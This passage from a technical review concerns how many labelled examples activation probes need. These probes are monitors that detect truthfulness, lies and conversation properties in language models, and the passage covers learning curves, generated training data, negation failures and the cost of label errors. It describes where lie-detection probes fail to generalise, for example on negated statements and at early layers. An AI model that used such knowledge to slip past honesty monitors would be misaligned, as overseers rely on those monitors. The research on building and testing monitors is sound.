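Extra negatives raise AUROC when positives are very scarce, but make almost no difference to it once there are 50 or more positives. For honesty, however, the gain in recall does not shrink as positives are added, and recall matters more than AUROC for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. The averages cover only the five best probe types, so they may also be too optimistic for a developer who has to pick a type in advance.

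A calculation for mass-mean probes explains most of the AUROC pattern. The variance of the difference between the two class means is proportional to $1/n_{+} + 1/n_{-}$, where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Five of each give a sum of 0.4, while five positives and 340 negatives give 0.203, about the same as ten of each. Adding any number of negatives to a balanced training set therefore reduces the variance by no more than doubling the whole set would. Doubling helps a lot where the learning curve is steep and very little near the plateau.

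The advantage of extra negatives did not clearly carry over from email spam to text-message spam. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150.

They also repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With the same number of positive examples, probes on larger models often did better, most clearly with ten or fewer. The trend was uneven. On text messages, some probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat those on the 4-billion-parameter model. The overall trend agrees with Wu and Wei's finding that the half-gain size falls as models grow, though spam is an easy concept for current models.

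### Padding real examples with generated ones

A language model can also write more positive examples when real ones are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it to write five new ones at a time, varying their structure. Each request included all the real and generated emails so far, and their program rejected any batch that contained an exact duplicate.

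For the five best probe types, one generated email per real one worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails would have. Averaged over all 13 types, two generated emails per real one worked slightly better. Expanding the set to 10 or 20 times its original size lowered performance, especially when there were very few real emails to start with. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. When they read the generated emails, they also found that some were very similar to one another.

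The damage was greatest for probes that compare an email with the average of each class, probably because a large batch of similar emails moves the average. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, kept improving even at 20 times.

This test gives little evidence about generated lies or false statements, because Tyagi and Heimersheim ran it only on spam. An email that imitates spam is spam whatever it claims, so its label is almost certain to be correct. A language model asked for a false statement can write a true one by mistake, so padding a truthfulness dataset with generated statements would risk wrong labels in addition to the problem of repetitive style.

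### Where the curves flatten, and why they differ

The next table summarizes the curves. For Wu and Wei, the last column comes from applying the 0.01 rule to their fitted formulas. The rows for Checkervarty concern properties other than truth and serve as a comparison.

| Source and task | Target model and probe | Sizes tried | Start of plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CHAIR*, TruthfulQA | Seven-parameter classifier | 1–20 questions | None shown, but gains are dependable from about 15 |
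| Gekhman and colleagues, four relations | Three 7B–9B models, logistic regression | 2,000 and 4,000 answers | 2,000 or fewer |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim, honesty | Llama-3.3-70B, 13 types | 1–150 positives | None reported |
| Checkervarty, high-stakes situations | Gemma-3-27B, linear on all tokens | 10–590 | 110–170 |
| Checkervarty, harmful replies | Same | 10–590 | 110–350 for three of four generators |
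| Checkervarty, following instructions | Same | 10–590 | 350 or more |
| Wu and Wei, Wikidata facts | Qwen2.5-0.5B, streaming | 32–1,000,000 | About 120,000 |
| Wu and Wei, Wikidata facts | Qwen2.5-7B, streaming | 32–1,000,000 | About 23,000 |
| Wu and Wei, Wikidata facts | Qwen2.5-7B, last-token | 32–1,000,000 | About 6,000 |
| Wu and Wei, Wikidata facts | Qwen2.5-72B, streaming | 32–1,000,000 | About 5,000 |

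The type of probe accounts for part of the spread. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe's half-gain size is about 110 labels, a tenth of the streaming probe's. This fits the accuracy formula for mass-mean probes, since the streaming probe has many more inputs. But the last-token probe's curve then rises more gradually, so its advantage shrinks: it reaches its plateau with about a quarter as many labels as the streaming probe, and that plateau is lower. On Qwen2.5-32B, the last-token probe did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the streaming probe did better with more. The last-token probe is therefore the better choice with a few hundred labels.

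The target model matters at least as much, and not only because of its size. For models of 8 billion parameters, Wu and Wei's formula gives the streaming probe a half-gain size of about 140 labels in the Qwen3.5 family and 1,200 in the older Qwen2.5 family. The corresponding plateaus are at about 3,000 and 23,000 labels. By the same formula, a Qwen2.5 model would have to be about 70 times larger than a Qwen3.5 model to need as few labels. Checkervarty's plateaus also differ between models. For harmful replies, the plateau was at 170 examples on Mistral-NeMo-12B but beyond 590 on Qwen3-8B.

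A developer could use a larger model instead of collecting more labels, but only if they are free to choose which model to monitor. In one of Wu and Wei's examples, reaching an error of 0.13 would take 14,900 labels on Qwen2.5-7B and 7,230 on Qwen2.5-14B.

Statement difficulty probably explains most of the rest. Marks and Tegmark used large cities in well-known countries, and Gekhman and colleagues used questions their target models had answered correctly. Many of Wu and Wei's subjects are obscure, and facts that a small model never learned raise the error floor. Testing on new relations makes the task harder still. When Checkervarty trained and tested on real conversations of a single kind, the median half-gain size was only 9 to 17 examples, depending on the concept. Junteng Liu and colleagues similarly found in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) that 10 examples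 per dataset were enough.

An early plateau can also be a bad sign, because a probe can reach it by picking up vocabulary when words alone predict the labels. Wu and Wei examined 14 public safety datasets, on subjects such as toxic comments and attempts to make a model misbehave. With 32 labels, the streaming probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on half of them. A classifier given only which words and word pairs each text contained, and no activations, scored between 0.70 and 1.00. Comparing a probe with a word-based classifier on the same split is a quick way to check for this problem.

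The choice of layer also affects the learning curve, because true and false statements are easier to separate in some layers than in others. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one fixed layer per model, which they name as a limitation. Wu and Wei chose from at least five depths for each last-token probe. Their streaming probe uses every layer, so it needs no such choice.

### Labels spent outside the training set

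Choosing a layer, setting a penalty and deciding when to stop training all take labelled data, which headline figures usually exclude. Checkervarty's smallest training sets have ten examples, but he decided when to stop training from each probe's score on a separate development set. That set contained 290 labelled conversations for harmful replies, 404 for following instructions and 1,908 for high-stakes situations. High-stakes probes levelled off at 110 to 170 training examples, but including the development set brings the total to more than 2,000 labels.

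Those labels contribute less than training examples would, because they are used only to choose which training checkpoint to keep. But they come from real conversations drawn from the same sources as the test data. A developer with ten labels and no development set would have to guess when to stop training, and could easily get worse results than those at the left-hand end of Checkervarty's curves.

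Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and chose the best one using a development set of about 200 questions. The target model had written up to 1,000 answers to each question, many of them identical, so this set probably contains many more labelled answers than the training set. Another language model labelled the answers by comparing each with a known correct one, so labelling took little human work beyond the researchers' hand check of 1,080 of its decisions.

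Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation data for their main results. They fixed all the settings beforehand, reasoning that someone with three confirmed lies cannot spare any for tuning. In an additional experiment, they tuned the penalty on a separate balanced set. Their graphs do not count the positives in that set, so a point plotted at one positive example in that experiment depends on more than one.

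A monitor that must decide whether to raise an alarm also needs labels to set its cut-off. Azaria and Mitchell used about 74 labels to choose a new cut-off for OPT-6.7b's statements.

Small validation sets also make it hard to tell which layer is best. Suppose probes on all 32 layers of a model had a true accuracy of 90% and made errors independently. On 100 validation statements, the best-looking layer would typically score about 96%. In practice, probes on different layers make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the best layer's score is still too high to report as the probe's accuracy.

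Cross-validation lets a researcher use every label in a small training set for both training and validation. The researcher divides the training statements into, say, five parts, trains the probe on four, validates it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for validation. All statements about one fact should go into the same part. If the true statement about Paris is in the training data and the false one is in the validation data, the score will partly reflect what the probe has learned about Paris.

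## More kinds of statement or more of each kind

The breadth of a training set is the number of kinds of statement it contains, and its depth is the number of examples of each kind. With 400 labels, a researcher could label 400 statements about cities, or ten statements from each of 40 datasets. Once a probe's performance on one kind of statement has plateaued, more examples of that kind bring no measurable gain on it. Whether it would help more to use the remaining labels on other kinds depends on how similarly the target model represents the different kinds.

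### One dataset against forty-one

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* provides the most direct comparison for truthfulness, using 49 datasets that Liu and colleagues assembled across 17 types of task. The tasks include trivia questions, school science exams, film reviews, news summaries and sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. Each example pairs an input with a correct or incorrect answer. A favourable film review followed by "Positive" therefore counts as true, which is a looser notion of truth than the one that applies to a statement like "Paris is in France".

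They set aside three types of task for testing: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion, with eight datasets between them. The other 41 datasets were available for training. The main target model was the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

A logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA alone labelled 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54% of answers in the eight test datasets. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 63%. The table shows how the probes' average accuracy on those eight datasets changed as the training data became broader.

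| Training data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets, none from the test dataset's type of task | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Those 41, plus other datasets of the same type of task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All of these, plus the test dataset's own training examples | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Training on more kinds of statement raised the probes' accuracy on tasks outside their training data from near chance to about 70%. That is a large improvement but still a modest accuracy, and asking the model directly, this time with worked examples for most datasets, gave 65%. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. The mass-mean probe scored 83% on science exam questions and 59% on questions people had typed into Google. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the mass-mean probe reached 74%, only about one percentage point better than asking the model.

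Using TruthfulQA may make the benefit of breadth look larger than it is, because it is an unusual training set. Many of its false answers are popular misconceptions, so the features that mark them as false could be missing or even reversed in ordinary trivia. A probe trained on a more typical single dataset might have transferred better than 54%.

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues went from one type of training task to 14. Each added task also brought more examples, so this trend alone doesn't show whether the variety of tasks or the number of examples raised accuracy. Their other experiment separated the two by keeping all 41 datasets and reducing the number of training examples from 800 per dataset to as few as 10. Accuracy stayed about the same. Ten examples from each of 41 datasets therefore did much better than a training set of up to 800 examples from TruthfulQA.

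Besides those 410 training labels, the researchers used thousands more to choose the probe's inputs. The probe takes its input from selected attention heads, which are components within a layer that move information between tokens. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 of them. The researchers used 100 validation examples for each training dataset, or 4,100 labels in total, to find the heads on which a trial probe was most accurate, and they gave the final probe only those heads' outputs. They used further labelled examples from the training tasks to decide how many heads to keep and how many activations to take from each.

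Selecting a few dozen heads out of 1,024 is a large part of finding the truth direction, so someone with only 410 labels in total might get a noticeably worse probe. The extra labels took little work to obtain here because they came with existing datasets, but they would take much more in a field without such datasets.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write the false answers in five of the 41 training datasets and four of the eight test datasets. For most of the others, they took wrong options from multiple-choice tests or swapped the correct label for an incorrect one. The training data were therefore mostly curated, but half the test datasets measure how well a probe recognises falsehoods written by a language model.

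This may explain part of the jump in the table's last row. In the two summarisation datasets, the true summaries came with the dataset and GPT-4 wrote the false ones. Adding those datasets' own training examples raised the logistic regression probe's accuracy from 66% to 90% on one and from 85% to 96% on the other. The gains on the other six datasets were between 3 and 7 points. The larger gains could mean that the probe learned to recognise GPT-4's style, or that no other dataset in the collection resembles summarisation closely enough to help.

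The mass-mean probe hardly benefited from the same examples. Its direction is an average over all the training data, and one dataset among 49 barely changes that average. Logistic regression can give weight to a feature that is useful for only one dataset, which helps on test data of that kind but can hurt on other data. On unseen tasks, the mass-mean probe was slightly better than logistic regression for all three models Liu and colleagues tested.

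### The word "not"

The variety of statements can matter even when the facts stay the same. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe that has learned to detect truth should classify both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" correctly, so this failure suggests that the probes had learned something else.

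Plausibility is the property a probe is most likely to detect instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability Llama-2-70B gives it is 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for their negated versions. For Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'giraffe'"), the figures are 0.95 and −0.89. A probe can therefore do very well by detecting plausible text if it is trained only on plain statements, but not if it is trained on both versions.

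Their probes trained on likely and unlikely text, without any truth labels, were accurate on plain Spanish translations but did worse than chance where true statements tend to be improbable. A good score on plain statements can therefore be misleading. Testing a probe on negated statements is an easy check that more plain test statements cannot replace.

Adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer, even to unrelated subjects. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers labelled over 95% of the plain Spanish translations correctly. Adding opposites also doubled the number of training statements, which may have contributed to the improvement. The larger number is unlikely to explain it, though, because adding more plain city statements would have left the link between truth and plausibility intact.

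A more accurate probe does not always identify a direction that the target model uses. Marks and Tegmark shifted the model's activations for false statements along each probe's direction and measured how far its output moved towards "true". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident as it was about true statements. For mass-mean probes on the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated statements to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" comparisons reduced it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it made probes more accurate. They had no explanation for this drop. It matters little for classifying statements, but it is a reason for caution about calling the broader probe's direction "the" truth direction.

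Bao and colleagues argue that the inconsistency lies in the target model, rather than in the probe as Levinstein and Herrmann had claimed. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. For the more capable models, the type of probe made very little difference. However, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so some of the successful probes may have been only slightly better than guessing.

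How well a probe generalises also depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on other plain city statements. But the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated city statements, ranking nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes in the middle layers did well on both plain and negated statements.

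To explain this, Poulis and colleagues used a distinction from Bürger and colleagues (2024) between two directions in the activations. A general direction separates true from false in both plain and negated statements, while a second direction does so in plain statements but reverses for negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction is stronger.

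Layer 12 is also the layer that Bao and colleagues chose for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of their probes' failures on negation may therefore come from reading the model a few layers too early. If so, moving to a later layer would give much of the benefit of training on negated statements, without new training labels. Choosing that layer would still require a few negated statements for validation, because every layer from the fourth onwards looks excellent on plain statements.

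### Conjunctions, counting and sums

Probes generalise better across other changes of logical form. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, both plain and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe did better than chance on every topic, though scores for "or" were lower on three of the six topics. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes transferred well from single statements about cities to pairs joined by "and".

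Probes transferred poorly to statements that required the model to count. One task uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on 1,400 of these five-city statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on others like them, while one trained on two-city statements scored 0.57 on the five-city ones. The model can check a two-city list by comparing two facts, without counting, and the problem began with lists of three.

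At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and joined statements about cities, but probes trained on arithmetic expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three. Similarity of subject is therefore a poor guide to which kinds of statement can replace each other. A better guide may be whether the model has computed the answer by the layer the probe reads.

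It is worth labelling statements that involve counting over five cities, because the activations contain a usable signal for them, but along a direction that simpler statements do not reveal. For three-operation arithmetic, a probe reached only 0.59 in one setting even when trained on 700 examples of exactly that kind, so neither more kinds of statement nor more examples of each kind is likely to help much, at least for a linear probe on the last token. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the difference. Their largest model has 9 billion parameters.

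Changing the prompt can improve transfer without any new labels. With "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probe trained on single sums reached an average AUROC of 1.0 on the city statements. The probe trained on two-operation expressions, which had transferred weakly without the question, reached 0.96. But the question also changed the truth direction. For simple facts, the directions with and without it were almost perpendicular in some layers, so a probe trained on bare statements may fail on statements that follow the question. Role-play and rewording can also make a probe fail.

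Moving from statements to questions is a larger change of form. Bao and colleagues tested their statement-trained probes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on TriviaQA, for which the target model wrote 20 answers to each question. They conclude that the probes transfer effectively to question answering, though Poulis and colleagues describe this transfer as weaker than transfer across logical forms. Exam questions differ from simple statements in subject, difficulty and clarity at once, so this experiment cannot show which of these a training set should have covered.

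### Measuring how far one kind covers another

The experiments on truth show that adding more kinds of statement helps more in some cases than in others, but none of them measures how the number of labels needed depends on transfer between kinds. Checkervarty measures this for his three other properties: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. He has 14 test sets, four for each of the first two properties and six for the third, with 6,462 conversations in total. Each set represents one kind of conversation. For example, one of the instruction sets contains needless refusals, and another contains replies that contradict a document the user supplied.

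Four language models wrote the training conversations. The general prompt contained only a definition of the property and an example, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. With the detailed prompt, cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 reduced AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 for high-stakes situations, by 0.01 to 0.06 for harmful replies and by 0.08 to 0.21 for following instructions.

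Checkervarty fitted the S-shaped curve $A(n)$ described earlier to 492 learning curves. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for following instructions. Differences between test sets, mostly between the three properties, accounted for 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size, while the generator, target model and prompt together accounted for less than 10%. Only the medians deserve much trust, because the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves that rose at all.

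An obvious explanation is that following instructions has six kinds of conversation where the others have four. To test it, Checkervarty trained three sets of probes for each test set. One used only conversations of the same kind as the test set, one used the whole mixture, and one used the mixture without that kind. He summarised the results with three quantities:

- $R$ is the half-gain size of the mixture divided by that of the test set's own kind. It is 1 if any kind of conversation can replace any other, and equals the number of kinds, $K$, if none can.
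- $G$ is the gain in AUROC from the mixture without the test set's own kind, as a share of the gain from the whole mixture.
- $T$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds from the same source.

He repeated the whole test with real conversations. The table gives medians. $R$ is a median of ratios, so it does not equal the ratio of the two half-gain columns.

| Property and source | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | $R$ | $G$ | $T$ | Level, own kind |
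|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Instructions, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Harmful replies, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Harmful replies, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| High stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| High stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

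A probe can learn any single kind of conversation from few examples, whichever property it detects. The properties differ mainly in how much training on one kind helps with the others. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between following instructions and the other two properties with generated conversations, and 66% with real ones. Leaving one kind out of the training data entirely loses about 5% of the gain for high-stakes situations, compared with a third to a half for following instructions.

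Mean-difference directions can transfer well even at a large angle to each other if the classes are far apart. Checkervarty found the directions for different kinds almost perpendicular under all three properties, yet the direction for one kind of high-stakes situation classified the others with a median AUROC of 0.95. This seems to conflict with the theory of mass-mean probes, in which perpendicular truth directions allow no transfer, but the small departure from perpendicular probably explains the result. The participation ratio, which Checkervarty used to measure spread, was between 3.4 and 4.0. For four kinds, a ratio of 3.4 allows a cosine of about 0.24 between every pair of directions, which is enough for an AUROC of about 0.95 if the two classes each lie five standard deviations from their midpoint. Measuring $T$ is therefore safer than comparing directions.

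### Generated examples levelled off lower

The last column of the table shows the height of the plateau, which depends more on the source of the examples than on the property. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind had a fitted plateau between 0.99 and 1.00. Probes trained on generated conversations of the same kind had one between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more generated conversations did not close the gap.

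Checkervarty's method for deciding when to stop training should, if anything, have favoured the generated conversations. He used a development set of real conversations for the probes trained on generated ones, and a generated set for the probes trained on real ones. A developer with no real examples might therefore see a larger gap. However, the own-kind curves for generated data stop at 80 examples, so their levels are partly extrapolated. The labels for the real conversations also came largely from language models, and people checked 30% to 40% of the labels for harmful replies and instructions.

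Better prompts raised the level. With 590 conversations about following instructions, the detailed prompt improved AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators and by 0.03 for the other. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 read the real conversations for six of the test sets and wrote five prompts for each. The choice among those five changed the level by as much as 0.23. Prompts that stayed close to the test set changed the half-gain size by a factor of at most about 1.2. Because Claude had read the test conversations, a developer should not expect to match its best prompts.

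Knowing which kind of conversation to generate was not always enough to reproduce it. On one test set of harmful replies, a probe trained on conversations written for a different kind did better than one trained on conversations written for that set, whichever model wrote them. A generated dataset can therefore cover many topics and still miss the features that matter.

### Estimating the labels for a mixture of truth statements

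Training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others takes much less work than tracing learning curves. Checkervarty offers a rule for turning the result into an estimate of $R$:

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

$R$ changes linearly with $T$ between two cases. When transfer is perfect ($T = 1$), $R$ is 1 and the mixture needs no more examples than a single kind. When transfer is no better than guessing ($T = 0.5$), $R$ is $K$ and each kind needs as many examples as it would alone.

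Suppose a researcher plans a truth dataset with five kinds of statement: plain facts, negated facts, facts joined by "and", comparisons of numbers, and answers to questions. Probes trained on one kind have a typical AUROC of 0.7 on the others. Then

$$R = 1 + 2 \times 4 \times 0.3 = 3.4.$$

If a single kind of truth statement had a half-gain size of 7 to 17 examples, as in Checkervarty's experiments, the mixture's half-gain size would be about 24 to 58 examples in total, or 5 to 12 of each kind. If the curve has a steepness of 1, reaching 90% of the improvement would take nine times as many, or about 210 to 520 in total. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured $R$ on 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones. Even an error of a factor of two in either direction would widen the range for the mixture's half-gain size to between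 12 and 116 examples.

The rule can be crudely checked against Liu and colleagues' data. Under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier, their 54% accuracy when transferring from TruthfulQA corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. With 41 kinds, the rule gives an $R$ of about 36, and so a half-gain size of 250 to 610 examples, or 6 to 15 per dataset. Ten per dataset was enough in their experiment, so the estimate is the right order of magnitude. This is weak support, because TruthfulQA may transfer unusually badly and the half-gain size is not the size at which performance levels off.

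The rule works better for comparing properties than for planning a particular dataset. Checkervarty found that $T$ ranked his three properties correctly but did not predict which test sets within one property would need more examples. For truth, a low $T$ would be a good reason to include every kind of statement the probe will be used on, but it would not show which kind should get the most labels or how accurate the finished probe will be.

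Truth also differs from his three properties in ways that could make the estimate wrong. The target model explained only 1% to 2% of the variance in his half-gain sizes, but Wu and Wei's half-gain sizes for facts differed more than thirtyfold between their smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Judging truth probably depends more than recognising a harmful reply does on obscure facts the model may never have memorised. The range of 7 to 17 is a guess until somebody measures the half-gain size for a single kind of truth statement on the model in question.

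Transfer between kinds of truth statement can also be worse than chance, which the rule does not account for. The early-layer probes that reversed on negated statements had a $T$ close to 0, for which the formula gives an $R$ of 9 with only five kinds. If the directions for two kinds were exactly opposite, no linear probe could classify both, however many labels it was trained on. It would be better to probe a different layer.

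Measuring $T$ on generated statements is also risky, because statements from one generator may resemble each other in ways that real ones do not. For following instructions, $T$ was 0.80 between generated kinds and 0.59 between real ones. The rule gives an $R$ of about 3 for the generated kinds and about 5 for the real ones, so a researcher who relied on the generated figure would have planned for roughly 40% too few examples.

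## How a language model is used to write true and false statements, and what can go wrong

The way researchers prompt a language model largely determines how similar its statements are to each other. The quick way is to request, for example, a hundred true and a hundred false statements about geography and train a probe on them without checking them. A more careful way is to request fewer statements at a time and check their labels against another source.

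### From a list of topics to a training set

A researcher building a generated dataset would go through roughly these steps:

1. Choose the topics and list subjects within each, such as rivers or chemical elements. A generator that picks its own subjects may keep returning to a few famous ones.
2. Ask the generator for a true statement about each subject, for example "The Nile flows into the Mediterranean Sea."
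3. Ask it to make the statement false by changing one detail and nothing else: "The Nile flows into the Black Sea."
4. Balance the set. It should contain as many true statements as false ones, and the Black Sea should appear in true statements about as often as in false ones.
5. Remove duplicates and close paraphrases before splitting the data, and keep all statements about one fact on the same side of the split.
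6. Verify the labels against a source other than the generator.
7. Find out which facts the target model knows, and remove the others or put them in a class of their own.

The small edit in step 3 keeps the subject, length and grammar the same. It also produces pairs of statements about one subject, which reduce the number of labels needed to train a mass-mean probe. A researcher who asks the model to write false statements from scratch loses both advantages.

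An edit meant to make a statement false can still produce a true one. Changing "Tripoli is in Libya" to "Tripoli is in Lebanon" leaves it true, because Lebanon has a Tripoli too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad handled this problem in their curated data by recording every correct city-country pair when several countries had a city of the same name. For statements about medicines, they chose false uses that shared no words with the correct ones.

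### Two early datasets

The dataset that Azaria and Mitchell built from tables and ChatGPT's output contains 6,084 statements about cities (1,458), companies (1,200), animals (1,008), chemical elements (930), inventions (876) and scientific facts (612). Each row of the elements table listed a name, an atomic number, a symbol, a standard state, a group and one distinguishing property. To make a false statement, they replaced the correct value with one from another row, drawing again if the two matched. The table determines the label, so nobody has to judge each sentence.

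One of ChatGPT's scientific facts was "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain", and its opposite replaced "cloudy" with "clear". Such statements could not be checked against a table, so people had to check them. The 48 facts then removed are about 7% of the output if they are single statements, or 14% if each was removed with its opposite. The share of wrong labels was probably lower, because a checker might also question a statement for being vague.

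Another way to get false statements is to collect a model's mistakes. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, did this with GPT-3 to build CommonClaim, a dataset of 20,000 statements. They prompted the model for statements with openings such as "A random fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:", without asking for false ones. They used a classifier to remove the 15% of sentences that looked least like factual claims, and simple rules to remove sentences with pronouns, numbers or fewer than four words. To limit repetition, they grouped sentences with similar embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and sampled evenly from the groups.

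Two paid workers labelled each statement according to whether a typical adult would find it accurate. After looking at GPT-3's output, Casper and colleagues added a third label, "neither", for opinions ("Rainforests are amazing places."), vague claims and obscure facts. In the final dataset, 60% of statements are labelled true, 22% false and 18% neither.

The two workers chose the same label for 60.5% of statements. For another 27.7%, one chose true or false and the other chose "neither", and the dataset uses the true or false label. For the remaining 11.7%, one chose true and the other false. They therefore disagreed on about 18% of the statements that both labelled true or false. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each mislabelled about 10% of these statements, but only about 1% of the labels they agreed on were wrong. A researcher could keep only the agreed labels,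 but would lose a third of the statements that count as true or false.

### Models as labellers

In both datasets, people checked or chose the labels. In larger datasets, a language model often does this. The label it gives to existing text depends on the model's factual knowledge and how it interprets the text. When a model is asked to write a false statement, however, the label comes from the request, so it is wrong if the model doesn't write what the researcher asked for.

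In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used different models to write the text and to label it. The target models wrote long answers on subjects such as people's lives and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then extracted names, dates, numbers and citations from the answers and checked them with web search. Occasionally it returned a phrase that was not in the answer. The researchers removed these by matching every phrase against the original text, though this could not correct a wrong label on a phrase that did appear there.

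People who checked 50 phrases without seeing Claude's labels agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. In a larger test, a language model inserted 904 errors into rephrased Wikipedia text, so the researchers knew where every error was. Claude caught 81% of them but failed to confirm 16% of the phrases it checked in unaltered passages. Obeso and colleagues caution that Claude may do worse on real answers, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to verify.

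*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares labels from GPT-5 mini with the human labels in TruthfulQA, and *CrossHallu* (2026) compares labels from GPT-4o with human labels. The next table shows these results and two others.

| Labeller | What it labelled | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (*Max-pooling Network Revisited*) | 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o (*CrossHallu*) | 180 pairs of questions and answers | 91.1% |
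| Claude Sonnet 4 with web search (Obeso and colleagues) | 50 phrases from long answers | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (Casper and colleagues) | 20,000 CommonClaim statements | 54%, choosing from three labels |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks differ. Labelling CommonClaim means judging what is common knowledge, and even the two workers often disagreed about that. People can be far more consistent when they have verified answers to compare against. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators with such answers reached a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa in *CrossHallu* was 0.82, and ChatGPT's on CommonClaim was about 0.25, calculated from the published counts.

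Asking the same model twice is a weak check on its labels. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, GPT-5 mini first judged short answers against a reference answer. It then rejudged the ones it had marked wrong, this time from its own knowledge, and the researchers discarded any it now marked correct. This removed between 3% and 25% of answers, depending on the dataset and target model. For a set of long answers without references, GPT-5 mini relied on its own knowledge both times, and the check removed only 1% to 7%. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that these labels were better, since a model that has learned something false will probably repeat the mistake.

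### What random label errors cost

Random label errors in the training set are tolerable because more data can make up for them. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels in each class is wrong. With the class centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, the statements labelled true then have an average of

$$(1-e)\mu + e(-\mu) = (1-2e)\mu,$$

and those labelled false have an average of $-(1-2e)\mu$. The mass-mean probe's expected direction is the same as before, but the signal is weaker and the chance error $\varepsilon$ is about as large:

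$$w = (1-2e)\mu + \varepsilon$$

In the accuracy formula for mass-mean probes, this is equivalent to replacing $n$ with $n(1-2e)^2$, so the researcher needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many statements to reach the same accuracy.

Errors in the test set lower the measured accuracy instead. A probe with true accuracy $a$ agrees with a correct label when it is right and with a wrong label when it is wrong, so its measured accuracy is

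$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

| Share of wrong labels | Training statements needed | Measured accuracy of a 95% probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times as many | 94.1% |
| 5% | 1.23 times as many | 90.5% |
| 10% | 1.56 times as many | 86.0% |
| 20% | 2.78 times as many | 77.0% |

Adding test statements with the same error rate makes the figures in the last column more precise but does not raise them. Measured AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 in a similar way, so with 5% of test labels wrong, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.99 would score 0.94.

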